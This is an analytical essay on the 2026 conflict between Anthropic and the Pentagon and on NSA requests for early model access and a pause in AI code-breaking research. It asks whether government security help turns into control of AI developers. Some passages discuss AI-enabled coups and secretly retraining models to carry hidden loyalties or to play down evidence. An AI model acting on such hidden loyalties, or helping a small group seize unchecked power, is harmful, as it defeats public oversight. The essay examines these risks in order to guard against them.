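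Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside neighbouring words in the statute, including "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate, deceptive interference. Under a broader reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The worry is reasonable, because every AI developer decides through training what its model will refuse. If that alone makes a supplier a risk, the law applies to OpenAI and Google as much as to Anthropic, and which of them gets the label depends only on whether the secretary is displeased with it. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's wording indicated a different kind of threat.

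### The NSA loses access

While the lawsuits continued, parts of the government wanted to work more closely with Anthropic. In April 2026 the company announced Mythos and briefed officials before offering it to outsiders. Judge Lin of the Northern District of California noted news reports that the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department, had begun using it. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together. Judge Lin thought this interest was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

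In June, parts of the NSA lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). This shows that officials who can decide what agencies buy can also deprive those agencies of a tool they want. It does not show a supplier withholding a model to pressure an agency, because the restriction came from the president's staff and not from Anthropic. The loss harms security because the NSA defends government networks and Mythos 5 is a leading model for finding flaws.

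Leaving was not easy for the Pentagon either. In early March its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by the start of September. On 10 September, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic. The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the rest should follow within weeks. Replacing one supplier thus took more than six months, even with several rivals ready to take over.

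### Should a supplier set limits on a government?

The government first argues that decisions about military AI should be made by people who are accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can pass laws on surveillance and weapons, but Amodei is not an elected official. If a company can forbid uses that the law allows, its executives are making a small part of defence policy. Hegseth told Anthropic that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The D.C. Circuit's majority agreed that weighing these risks was a job for the president and the secretary.

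There is also a practical worry, because commanders need to know before an operation that their software will work. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed that officials phone the company for permission whenever they needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's part in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks.

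These incidents are better grounds for changing supplier than for a finding of danger. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the Venezuelan operation, and the company did nothing to stop it. One known set of refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. A phone call during a battle would be unworkable, but the Pentagon could have rejected that proposal without rejecting every limit.

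Anthropic's side can also answer the argument from democracy. "Lawful" often means whatever the executive branch's own lawyers have approved, sometimes in secret. The NSA collected Americans' telephone records in bulk for years under a reading of the law that a federal appeals court rejected in 2015. A contract limit gives some protection in the years before a court or Congress intervenes. That protection is weak and unaccountable, since a company can drop the limit whenever it likes, but the government is also free to buy elsewhere.

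The principle that elected officials should run the military is compatible with the principle that they should not punish a company for refusing to help, and the Pentagon could have respected both by letting its contract with Anthropic end. The disagreement is about how far the government may extend a refusal to buy. Removing Claude from military systems, including those that contractors run, is close to an ordinary choice of supplier. Ordering contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even on civilian work, was an attempt to damage the company, and the government did not defend that order in court.

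### What the other developers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful purposes but limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. These limits rely on existing law and Pentagon policy. The model runs only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters, and some OpenAI engineers have clearances to work with the military. After public criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans and said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement.

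Amodei dismissed these safeguards in an internal memo as "safety theater". That seems too harsh in one respect, because if OpenAI does run its own filters, it can block requests technically, which Anthropic could not do once it had delivered Claude Gov. But limits tied to existing policy last only as long as that policy does, and the Pentagon can change its policy on autonomous weapons without asking Congress.

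The other developers seem to have kept less control over how the government uses their AI. Axios reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to any lawful use of its AI on classified systems. According to The Information, Google agreed in April to let the government use its AI for any lawful purpose. Its contract stated an intention to avoid mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation. In May the Pentagon announced classified agreements with a larger group that included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), but not Anthropic.

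Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit while their employers were selling to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon never got Anthropic to permit the two uses, but other companies agreed to broad terms within weeks, so competition gave it much of what the threats had not. One company's refusal protects the public from a particular use only if its rivals also refuse, or if its model is so much better that the government will accept its terms.

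### Purchasing pressure and security help

Nothing in this history shows an agency using protection against foreign spies to pressure a developer. Judge Lin recorded threats to cancel business, frighten off customers and compel supply. The officials who made them did not threaten to withhold warnings about hackers or stop guarding anything, and they had little protection to withdraw. The dispute is good evidence that the executive branch will press hard for control over how it uses a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that partnership gives governments control.

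Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests what lets a company refuse. Anthropic had many other customers and could go to court. It could also train the next model, an ability the Pentagon could not take away by keeping the copies it already used. A developer whose training machines, engineers and research methods were all under government guard might find it harder to rely on that ability.

Anthropic's refusal was expensive but has not ruined the company so far. The government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began. Judge Lin attributed the rise to the injunction, which had kept the worst measures from taking effect. A smaller company, or one that sold mainly to the military, might have given in before a court could intervene.

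Cooperation on other matters has continued. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was developing secret safety measures with AI companies.

As of early December 2026, the label under the 2018 law still stands, but the one under the 2010 law does not. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, was among those who supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because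 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to buy Claude again.

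## How could help with security turn into control of the systems?

Critics of partnership worry about a developer that, unlike Anthropic, relies on an agency to vet its researchers and guard its machines. Aschenbrenner favours government involvement, but he described that situation more bluntly than most critics do. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that intelligence agencies would at least have to run security for AI developers, and added that "they're already controlling access to everything."

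Aschenbrenner was writing about a future with vastly superhuman AI, in which he expected the government to be closely involved under any arrangement. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that security alone would almost be reason enough for a government project, whose researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. He therefore accepts much of the claim that partnership gives governments control, but thinks control by an elected government is safer than control by a company.

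### The critics' case

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe the winner would gain a decisive military advantage over other states. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that, if so, whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage at home. A company, a project leader or "part of the US national security establishment" could overpower everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far more likely.

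*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the British research group Forethought, argues that because a president has limited time, the White House could involve itself more deeply in one AI project than in five. That project would gain government resources, and the government and the project would become less independent of each other.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why independence matters. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out orders. A leader with exclusive access to AI that could do this work would no longer need their consent. Davidson and colleagues apply this argument to heads of state and military officials as well as company executives.

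These works mostly concern a single national project, or AI that could replace much of an army. They explain why control by a few officials would be dangerous, but not why security help would lead to it. Forethought even suggests that the government could secure several competing projects, and mentions defence contracting as an alternative to merging them. The claim that partnership gives governments control therefore depends on the specific steps by which security help could do so.

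| Mechanism | How protection becomes power | Does it need custody of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearances | Officials who vet staff can remove those who object | No |
| Classification | Staff who witness an abuse cannot lawfully describe it to most outsiders | No |
| Site approval | Officials can withdraw a company's permission to do secret work | No |
| Physical access | Guards can shut people out, and administrators can copy or alter the model | Guards do not, administrators do |
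| Dependence | A company that cannot replace its protection finds other requests hard to refuse | No, but custody makes it worse |
| Early knowledge | Officials who learn first what a model can do can use it first | No, but they need a working version |

Most of these mechanisms work even if the weights never leave the company's machines, so company custody of the weights only partly addresses the critics' concern.

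### Clearances and the courts

Suppose that everyone who works near the weights must hold a government clearance. Officials can then revoke the clearance of an engineer who objects to what they are doing, and the rest of the staff will notice. They can't make the company hire engineers loyal to them, and their power to remove people has a practical limit, because losing many skilled people would slow down work that the officials want.

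The US government has sidelined a leading scientist this way before. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and had later argued against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. He kept an academic post but lost his role as a government adviser. The energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

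American courts offer little help to people who lose a security clearance. Thomas Egan, a labourer at a naval submarine facility, lost his job when the Navy denied him a clearance, mainly because of his criminal record. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of that decision. The Court wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and the Tenth Circuit repeated that passage in *Hill v. Department of Air Force* (1988). Officials may grant a clearance only when doing so is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubts count against the applicant.

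Officials often cite *Egan* as proof that the president has unchecked power over access to secrets. Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, objected that the case was originally about what Congress had intended in a statute. ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued in a court brief that the president's power over clearances cannot be absolute, because Congress has legislated on them. If that is right, Congress could give AI researchers a right to court review when their clearances are revoked.

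Judges have mostly deferred to the government on security clearances. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, a defence contractor's employee claimed the Pentagon had revoked her clearance without due process, and the trial court dismissed the case because it thought it had no jurisdiction. FEDweek describes a 2024 ruling that *Egan* barred both the constitutional and statutory claims of an FBI employee who blamed the revocation of a clearance on race, national origin and protected speech. In April 2026 another appeals court applied *Egan* to a man who said his clearance had stalled because he had complained of disability discrimination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026).

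The Trump administration has openly used clearance revocation against its opponents. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) describes a March 2025 order for every agency head to revoke the clearances of named people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton. That August, the administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former national security officials. Newsday called revocation a "favored retributive tactic" of the president's second term.

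Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, was also on the March list and sued. In December 2025 a judge blocked the revocation of his clearance while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President*, the court held that it could not second-guess a prediction about national security but could review how the government had acted, which in this case was without considering Zaid individually. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that clearance decisions belong to the executive branch alone (Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored* (2026)). Law & Crime reported that Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority against Anthropic, said at the May 2026 hearing that the substance of a revocation was "just not for the Article III courts", meaning the ordinary federal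 courts. The appeals court had not ruled by June, according to the Knight Institute's *Amicus Brief* (2026).

Even if Zaid finally wins, officials could easily get around the ruling. PBS News' *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* reports that the judge left the government free to revoke his clearance for independent reasons. An official who wanted to remove a troublesome engineer could order an individual review of the engineer's clearance. Many AI researchers have foreign relatives or have worked abroad, so the reviewer would often find a plausible reason to revoke it.

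### An engineer who discovers an abuse

Suppose an engineer with a Top Secret clearance works at a developer that supplies a model to the NSA under a classified contract. The engineer notices that a senior official's staff have ordered extra training that makes the model play down evidence against the official's business partners and compile files on the official's political rivals. The staff have classified the work and restricted it to 12 named people.

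Inside the company, the engineer may discuss the work only with people who have a clearance and a "need to know", which means the programme's managers agree they need the information for their jobs. The chief executive may have a clearance but not be among the 12. Most board members probably have neither a clearance nor a need to know.

The law that protects defence contractors' employees from reprisals would not cover the engineer, because Congress excluded intelligence agencies from it, including the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. If an ordinary Pentagon office had bought the model, the law would protect the engineer for reporting an abuse of authority to company investigators, an inspector general or a member of Congress. If the company retaliated anyway, the engineer could eventually sue it in federal court.

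The engineer would have to rely on the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which works as follows.

1. The engineer takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether it is credible, and sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress.
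4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the engineer may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

This procedure nearly failed in its best-known case. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting intelligence director, on the Justice Department's advice, did not send it to Congress by the deadline. The committees received it about three weeks late, after the inspector general told them it existed. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Zaid was one of the officer's lawyers.

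The law forbids reprisals against the engineer, but officials in the same branch of government enforce most of that protection. Congress left it to the president to enforce the ban on punishing intelligence contractors' staff for lawful disclosures. Another provision bars agencies from revoking a security clearance in retaliation. The engineer could appeal to the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general for a review, but the provision gives no right to go to court.

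The engineer could lose access in the meantime. The Pentagon agency that handles contractors' clearances could suspend the clearance during an investigation, or the president could order it revoked, as in Zaid's case. The programme's managers could also act more quietly by taking the engineer's name off the list of 12, which would leave the clearance intact and give the engineer no revocation to appeal.

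Contractors' staff generally get a hearing if the government bars them from secret work, a protection that many officials lack. William Greene, a contractor's employee, lost his job in 1953 after the Navy secretary barred him from such work on the evidence of informants he never met. The Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that nobody had properly authorised this procedure, and President Eisenhower responded with an order providing for hearings. Courts still enforce procedures of this kind. In July 2026 a divided appeals court upheld an order that the CIA and the intelligence director's office must let dismissed officers appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*. But a hearing months later would not stop the training that the engineer had discovered.

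Giving classified information to a newspaper would be a crime. The Espionage Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest, and Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending a single report to a news site. California law protects employees who report catastrophic risks at frontier developers, but a state can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets.

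The congressional committees are therefore the engineer's best hope, because they can summon officials and cut off money without the president's permission. Classification removes most of the other people who might have stopped the abuse. An engineer who caught a chief executive doing the same thing on an ordinary commercial system would have more choices, including the police, a regulator and an outside lawyer. Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to people who report a suspected crime to the authorities in confidence.

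### Would voters and judges stop it?

Aschenbrenner replies to the critics that a company head would be more dangerous than a president. The American military could already seize power, he wrote in Situational Awareness, but a tested system of laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders restrains it. Company structures have restrained their leaders less well. OpenAI's board, for example, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

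His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that American institutions had nearly broken several times and that dictatorship is the historical norm. Patel also thought nationalisation could not be undone, so the government should wait for better evidence that it was necessary.

Aschenbrenner has the stronger argument when officials make decisions in public. If a president openly forbade the release of a model, the company could sue, newspapers could object and voters could respond. None of this is assured when an executive makes a similar decision in private. But voters and judges can't act on what they don't know about, such as the secretly retrained model. Officers who would refuse an illegal order are also less of a safeguard if the official no longer needs them to carry it out.

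Both sides want to train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers should program them to follow the constitution, and Katzke and Futerman want constitutional principles to override an operator's instructions. But people who control the training can remove the principles or add a hidden loyalty. Forethought thinks this would be easier to catch with several competing developers, because more outside experts would have the skill and motive to expose it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on interviews with more than 100 specialists, discusses how to set up a national project but also calls for oversight to stop any one person or group from using the system unchecked.

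Fear may weaken the checks further. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in a 1998 book that an issue becomes a security issue when leaders persuade an audience that it threatens survival, and that the audience then accepts measures it would normally reject. Some critics of Aschenbrenner apply this to his essays, arguing that describing AI as a matter of national survival helps create the emergency he says he is only predicting. The theory fits the deference judges show in clearance cases, but the effect can fade. Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records in 2015, almost 14 years after the September 2001 attacks.

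### Secrecy, sites and guards

Security help does not automatically let the government classify a company's research. Under the executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009, officials can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. An NSA warning about a fake login page would be classified, but the training method it helped protect would not. That could change if the company developed the method for the government under a contract, so a developer worried about control has reason to check what its contracts cover. The order also forbids classifying information to hide a crime, but leaves enforcement to the executive branch.

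Officials can also withdraw a company's facility clearance. The chair of the board, the most senior manager and the head of security normally need personal clearances, so a decision about one of them can put the company's at risk. A company that had to repeat Anthropic's 18-month wait might miss more than one generation of models. A developer whose training sites need no such approval would lose only its secret contracts. The SL5 Task Force's draft lets companies certify their own secure rooms, which reduces this risk as well as saving time.

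Officials gain different powers by supplying guards than by supplying system administrators. A guard can lock researchers out of a building but can't alter a model without a login. An administrator with access to the weights could copy them or change how the model behaves, perhaps without anyone noticing. Requiring two people from different employers to approve each action would make this harder.

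A government could also send police to a company that had never accepted its guards, but police normally need a warrant, and their arrival would alert the company's lawyers and the press. Having its own people already running the building would mainly let the government act faster and more secretly, before the company could object.

### Dependence and first use

A company becomes dependent on government help gradually. Suppose it builds its network around encryption devices that only the NSA can certify, hires only people with clearances, and relies on secret warnings to decide where to look for intruders. If officials then want the company to drop a limit on surveillance, they don't need to threaten it, because its executives can work out what would happen if they lost the agency's goodwill.

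No one has publicly documented an agency using protection in this way. Control Plane's *AI Is Already a National Security Concern* (2026), a newsletter issue, suggests that the Pentagon may have punished Anthropic so severely in order to intimidate other developers. If so, the punishment could make an implicit threat more believable. A company can limit its dependence by keeping civilian substitutes ready, such as the paired encryption devices in the Task Force's draft, but substitutes cost money and may be weaker.

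Early knowledge would give officials power even over a company that didn't depend on them. An agency that tests an unreleased model for dangerous hacking skills learns which software flaws the model can find. For some weeks, the agency's staff may know about flaws that nobody else does, and they could use them against a foreign target or a domestic critic before anyone fixes them. Testers need only a working version of the model, which can run on the company's machines, so this can happen as early as the second rung of the ladder. The NSA's 2026 proposals on access to models are directly relevant to this risk.

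A company can reduce the advantage by giving the same results to Congress, other agencies and the makers of the affected software at the same time. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar because they think the main danger comes from a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI. The company could also keep a record of every question the testers ask, though an agency might refuse to allow this because the record would reveal its interests.

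### The defence industry's experience

American defence companies have worked under security clearances for decades, at thousands of approved sites, and the government does not run them. The companies choose their own executives, pay dividends and decide which contracts to bid for. They sometimes have more bargaining power than the government. For example, the Pentagon did not acquire much of the technical data for the F-35 fighter, so it still relies on Lockheed Martin for repairs it would like to do itself.

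The comparison shows that clearances need not lead to state management, but it is less reassuring about control of the product. Lockheed Martin can't sell an F-35 to anyone without the government's approval. The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, and the company lost a customer that had planned to buy about 100 aircraft. If control means the power to decide who may use a system and for what, the government already controls the F-35. But that control comes from export law and the government's position as the main customer, and would exist even if nobody at the company held a clearance.

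Patel raised the same problem with Aschenbrenner. Patel could accept requiring companies to consult the White House before training a new model, but worried about a project that belonged to the military. Aschenbrenner asked whether Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's secret aircraft division, was part of the military, and added, "They call the shots." He did not make clear whether "they" meant the company or its customer, a distinction that matters a great deal for AI.

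Aschenbrenner also uses Boeing as a hopeful precedent. Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government, but it designs and sells airliners freely, and he expects AI companies to develop civilian products in the same way once the most dangerous period has passed. But unlike a fighter or an airliner, a single AI model can do both civilian and military work, such as writing advertisements and attacking computer networks, so a rule for the military product could also cover the civilian one.

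*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* is more optimistic. It argues that if AI resembles a general input that many industries combine with their own tools and data, a government can keep its weapons secret without controlling everyone who makes or buys the input. Armies already use commercial chips this way. The argument is convincing for most uses of AI, but less so for a model whose dangerous skills are contained in the model file itself.

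### The risk of a worse government

Supporters of partnership can accept all of this and still argue that the Chinese government, which has no independent courts or free elections to restrain it, may obtain an unprotected model. A developer that declined help because it feared American officials would then lose its system to less accountable ones.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that a national project would escape this danger. They argue that rivals would keep pace by stealing the results if spies could get in, and that a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it succeeded if they couldn't. Forethought likewise thinks that a single project would be harder to steal from but would attract more determined thieves. Both arguments apply less to security help spread over several companies, because such help would not signal a national bid for superiority in the same way.

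Foreign theft and domestic control also cause different kinds of loss. A foreign thief takes a copy of the model, and the developer keeps the original. A domestic official who took control of the model could also stop others from using it. But that official would need control of several American developers to have a monopoly, whereas one theft could be enough to help a foreign military.

Whether to accept government help depends on how much it changes the risks of theft and of abuse by officials, and on how bad each would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that help cuts the chance of theft from 50 to 20 per cent and raises the chance of serious abuse from 2 to 5 per cent. The fall in the first risk is ten times the rise in the second, so help is worth accepting unless abuse would be more than ten times as bad as theft. Someone who thinks theft would reduce the United States' lead by only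 a year, while abuse could end its democracy, might well believe abuse would be that much worse.

The balance between protection and government control also varies with the kind of help. A warning about a fake login page gives officials almost no power over the company. Compulsory security clearances are much harder to judge, because developers need the government's files most for vetting staff, but vetting also lets officials remove people even if those officials have no access to the model weights.

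## What did the NSA ask of AI developers in 2026?

In 2026 the NSA sought early access to unreleased AI models and asked several frontier developers to pause research that might break encryption. It neither had custody of the companies' systems nor guarded them. These events therefore test part of the claim that partnership gives governments control, by showing whether officials who have given a developer little protection can still influence what it builds and releases.

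### A voluntary programme with a secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, after postponing it in May. The order opens by saying the government will not stifle AI companies with "overly burdensome regulation", but it gave agencies 60 days to set up a programme for examining new models before release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, describes how the programme should work.

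1. Agencies maintain a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack computer systems.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model more widely.
4. The developer releases it first to "trusted partners", whom it selects together with the government.

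The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance approval for AI models, and it sets no penalty for declining to take part. Levi and colleagues, who are lawyers, thought a company that declined might still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, though the order sets no such condition. If they are right about the cybersecurity resources, a developer would in effect get government protection in exchange for showing the government its models.

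The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps to design the benchmark and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's civilian testing institute, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). NIST is a civilian agency with no spying role, but an intelligence agency applies the benchmark, since the NSA's director decides which models the programme covers, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

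Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but noted how extensive a system it sets up. The benchmark's secrecy adds to the government's influence, because a developer can't easily check whether the NSA has judged its model correctly. Levi and colleagues advised companies to consider getting security clearances for the staff who would deal with the classified tests, so even a voluntary programme can make a developer need government-approved employees.

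The administration finished the framework for the programme by 3 August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Tucker's report on the White House's secret safety measures included lawmakers' complaints that the administration's AI strategy was "ad-hoc".

### Access to all the models

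The NSA wants to use frontier models as well as test them. In June a presidential memo told national security agencies to make more use of these models, form deeper partnerships with AI companies, and guard the models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Bennet (2026) reported in *Tim Kosiba* that talks with developers were under way to carry out the voluntary testing order, and that the agency also hoped to acquire the best AI technology faster. Access could mean using a service that the company hosts, running a model inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba said people would always check that the agency's use of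 AI complied with the law. He did not name the companies involved or confirm that any of them had given the NSA an unreleased model.

The choice between these forms affects how much control the company keeps. A company that hosts the model can see how heavily the NSA uses it and can cut off access, but it may see nothing if the model runs inside a government system, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. An agency that obtained a model for a 30-day test might also be reluctant to give it up afterward, especially if the model had found software flaws useful for spying.

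On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The commitments centre on independent audits and companies' internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as self-regulation.

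Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Clayton oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report (VandeHei, 2026), says the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice. That is the reporter's inference, but the appointment does put the government's most visible AI body under an intelligence official instead of a civilian regulator.

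Clayton's main public intervention during the December alarm over encryption relied on persuasion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that he said developers must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord". He can publicly hold companies to a moral commitment, but he could not enforce it in court. A presidential task force can coordinate agencies, but it would normally need a power that Congress had given to one of those agencies to impose duties on private companies.

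### The pause in code-breaking research

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. One common method relies on how hard it is to work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Anyone who found a fast way to solve such problems could read private messages or forge the digital signatures that show a software update is genuine. NIST has approved newer "post-quantum" methods, which use different mathematics and should also resist quantum computers, but many organisations have not yet adopted them.

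Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, they had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption.

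The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report that cites two anonymous sources, gives the fullest account of what followed. Anthropic had been holding back AI code-breaking work since October, according to one of the sources, and Google nearly stopped its own in November. OpenAI also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine further cryptography research to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. Limiting knowledge of the work to a few people would make it harder to steal, and the coordination would let the NSA see it.

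The public learned about the problem through a confusing series of announcements. On 30 November Anthropic said that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the newer, post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On 2 December the NSA urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, citing private disclosures from AI companies, and eight technology companies backed the call. That same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues reported that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and the prices of cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, fell sharply.

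OpenAI and Anthropic tried to clear this up with a joint statement on 5 December. They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used encryption while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had described on 30 November. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not reveal their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses, and they did not mention a pause.

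A day later Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stronger restrictions and had shared its proposals with AI companies. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Developers would also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

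OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to do some of this. They said in a joint statement that they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The government thus got at least part of what one proposed rule would require without imposing it.

### What was a request and what was an order?

Reuters' sources and VandeHei describe the pause as a request, though some coverage calls it an order. The difference matters because a company can lawfully refuse a request, even if it would lose goodwill by refusing.

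VandeHei also made the more serious claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If this is accurate, officials have already decided whether some systems reach the public, which is the core of control. But his report does not name the models, companies or officials, or explain what rejection meant. It could mean that an official forbade a release, or that a company agreed to fix a problem first.

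| What officials sought | Form | What the public knew | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days' access before release | Voluntary programme | The order, but not the classified benchmark | The June order, which directs agencies and not companies |
| Access to all models | Talks with developers | The NSA's wish, but not who had agreed | The June order, for testing |
| A pause in code-breaking research | Request | Nothing until press reports months after the talks began | The June order gives no power to require it |
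| A say in what companies disclosed | Consultation | The companies' account on 5 December | None needed if companies agree |
| Clearances, a first look and limits on customers | Proposals | Reuters' report on 6 December | Undetermined |
| Delay or rejection of unreleased models | Unclear | Axios' report on 6 December | The June order disclaims any power to require approval |

If the government wanted to compel developers, one option would be export law. The Commerce Department has historically guarded against the spread of American encryption technology. Its rules can treat giving unpublished technology to a foreign employee inside the United States as an export. Those rules could restrict who sees a mathematical result, but they would not by themselves forbid anyone to look for one. Classification would be harder to apply to mathematics that a private company discovered with its own money.

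### Should the government decide?

On the podcast *The a16z Show* on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the government's role in code-breaking research. He called the research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He described encryption as a special case because of the government's strong interest in it.

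There is a good argument for this, because a company that published a working attack would expose banks, hospitals and foreign dissidents who had no part in the decision, and it could not take the information back. The NSA also has long experience judging how dangerous a weakness is. VandeHei wrote that no other federal agency had the skills and staff both to test the leading models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He concluded that the government's response looked like "smart, proactive thinking".

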